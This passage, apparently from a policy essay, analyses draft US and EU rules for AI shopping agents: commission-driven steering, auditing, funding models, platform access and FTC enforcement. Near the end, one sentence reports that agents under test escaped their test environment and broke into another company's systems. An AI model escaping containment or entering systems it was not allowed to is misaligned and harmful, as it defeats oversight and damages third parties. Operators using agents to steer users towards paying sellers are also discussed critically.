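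The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act covers online shops and booking sites (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists AI agents acting on people's behalf among the problems the proposal addresses, but argues that as a whole it still leaves too much of the work to users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, treat as an open question whether the text would protect consumers well where AI agents are concerned. The present directive generally allows the operator of a shopping agent to prefer a seller that pays it, as long as it discloses the payment, and the test for the proposal is whether operators could still do so.

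Existing British law could support part of the duty. The CMA could issue guidance that professional diligence requires agents to ignore merchant fees when ranking offers. The guidance would not bind a court, but operators would know what the CMA was likely to pursue.

### Whether existing law is enough

Existing law may not stop an operator from steering users. Opponents of a new statute can point out that agency law already forbids secret commissions and consumer law already punishes deception, but an operator may not legally be the user's agent, and it can steer users without lying. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that many AI laws apply only to listed uses, such as hiring or insurance, so they don't cover an agent that favors products that earn its operator a commission.

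A statute would also change the penalty. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek fines for breaking a specific trade rule. Warner's draft treats every violation as a breach of such a rule. This is a good reason to legislate even if existing law already forbids some steering.

### Whether anyone could audit compliance

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the technology to check compliance exists yet. An agent's written reasoning is not a reliable account of why it acted, and when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to any one of them. Users' wishes are also hard to determine, since a shopper may care about price, status and ethics at once. An agent's honest mistake about those wishes may be hard to distinguish from favouritism towards its operator.

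This objection is strong against judging a single purchase by the agent's motives, but weaker against judging an operator by its results. Honest mistakes should not consistently favour sellers that pay fees, so an auditor can look for that pattern across thousands of purchases. The draft's "pattern or practice" test suits such evidence, provided the FTC's regulations require records of rejected offers and their fees.

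Goodman also thinks the gap can be overcome, because a government with enough institutional capacity can drive the development of auditing methods and standards. Enforcement could begin with identical goods, where auditors don't have to work out what the user likes.

### Paying for a loyal agent

Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill to strain services that depend on behavioural advertising and to push operators towards subscriptions, flat fees or business sponsorship. Some users could lose access to a free agent. The draft is less restrictive than a complete ban on seller funding, since operators would lose the income from steering users but could still earn commissions on the best offers. Warner's office also mentions advertising that does not rely on tracking users as another possible source of income.

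The table compares ways to pay for an agent that has found the same item at $425 and $450. In the three commission rows, only the $450 seller pays a commission, which is 10%, or $45. The table omits fees that the user would pay either way.

| Funding | Operator's gain from choosing $450 | User's extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $0 | $25 |
| Flat fee per purchase, paid by the user | $0 | $25 |
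| Commission, all kept by the operator | $45 | $25 |
| Commission, half passed back to the user | $22.50 | $2.50 |
| Commission, all passed back to the user | $0 | −$20 |

A subscription removes the operator's incentive to prefer a seller or encourage a purchase, but it costs the same however little the user buys and does not reward the operator for searching widely. A flat fee per purchase suits occasional shoppers better. At $3 a purchase, it costs less than a $10 monthly subscription for anyone who makes fewer than 40 purchases a year. But the operator earns nothing if the user decides not to buy, so it has a reason to encourage purchases or split one order into two.

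If the operator passes the whole commission back, the $450 item costs the user $405 and becomes the best offer, so a loyal agent should choose it. The operator then has no stake in the choice, but it needs a subscription or a fee to cover its costs. If the operator passes back only half, the user still loses $2.50 on the $450 item while the operator makes $22.50. In this example, the operator would have to return more than 56% of the commission to make the $450 offer the cheaper one.

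Shops might raise their prices to fund rebates, as with any merchant fee. Credits that expire, or that the user can spend only through the same agent, are worth less than cash. A ban with no exception for rebates, like the EU's ban on payment for order flow, would be easier to enforce, but the user in this example would lose a $20 saving.

### The burden on platforms

Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, objects to any law that forces platforms to admit agents, arguing that it would override private contracts and make companies rebuild their systems before the industry has settled on standards. Agents also differ from human shoppers in speed and scale, since an operator can run thousands of copies at once. Rinehart would rather let the market experiment, and notes that most retailers have not followed eBay in shutting agents out. Shopify, for instance, allows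 them if a person reviews the order.

Rinehart also presents the opposing case from Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas, who argue that people should have a right to use an agent that works through their own browser and login, acts only at their direction, identifies itself and collects no more data than the purchase needs. They reason that people may hire a human shopper, so they should be free to use an artificial one.

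Warner's draft bill would let platforms limit excessive requests and charge for them, which partly answers the objection about volume. His office gives the example of an agent that checks one product's price thousands of times an hour. The security objection is harder to answer. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that mandatory access could give attackers more ways into a platform. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The bill would, however, let platforms set security conditions and shut out malicious agents.

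Congress could separate the bill's ban on self-dealing from its right of access, because an operator can refrain from steering whether or not Amazon admits its agent. The right mainly helps agents search more widely. If the right of access is too hard to pass, a duty to search accessible sellers would still be workable, though users might miss offers at some of the largest shops.

### Small losses and public enforcement

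Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, even if Congress gave users a right to sue. A user who has been steered usually doesn't know it, and would recover little by suing. Suppose an operator steers a million users once each from the $425 offer to the $450 one and earns a $45 commission each time. It makes $45 million, and its users lose $25 million. If one user in a thousand finds out and recovers the $25 loss, the operator pays $25,000. If each recovers the $45 commission instead, it pays $45,000, or 0.1% of what it made.

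A regulator can demand records from the operator and act for all the users at once. If it only made the operator refund each user's $25, the operator would keep $20 million of its gain. Making the operator surrender all the commissions would remove the gain, but only for operators that get caught. If the regulator catches one in four, the total sanction would have to be $180 million, or $135 per user on top of the $45 commission, to make steering unprofitable on average.

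Warner's draft allows penalties of that size because it would require the FTC to count each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule was $53,088 per violation in 2025, so the theoretical total for a million users would exceed $53 billion. Courts consider a company's ability to pay and would order far less. The FTC would have to prove that the operator knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule. The draft does not expressly require operators to surrender commissions. Adding that requirement would give the FTC a definite sum to claim before any argument about the size of the fine.

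The draft lets users complain to the FTC but gives them no right to sue. The omission looks deliberate, since another bill in Warner's package lets survivors of AI-generated child sexual abuse material sue. The Act would preserve state law that is consistent with it, so users could still bring whatever claims they have now. Genasci Smith and colleagues would also require operators to report serious incidents to the FTC, including financial damage and major departures from a user's instructions. These reports could expose expensive mistakes, but an operator that deliberately steers users would have little reason to report itself.

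The draft relies heavily on the FTC. Goodman warns that the agency has become more politicised and less independent since *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire its commissioners. The power to register operators is especially sensitive, because an operator that loses its registration loses its right of access to every large platform. The draft gives state attorneys general no role in enforcing the Act. Letting them sue as well would allow them to enforce it if the FTC chose not to.
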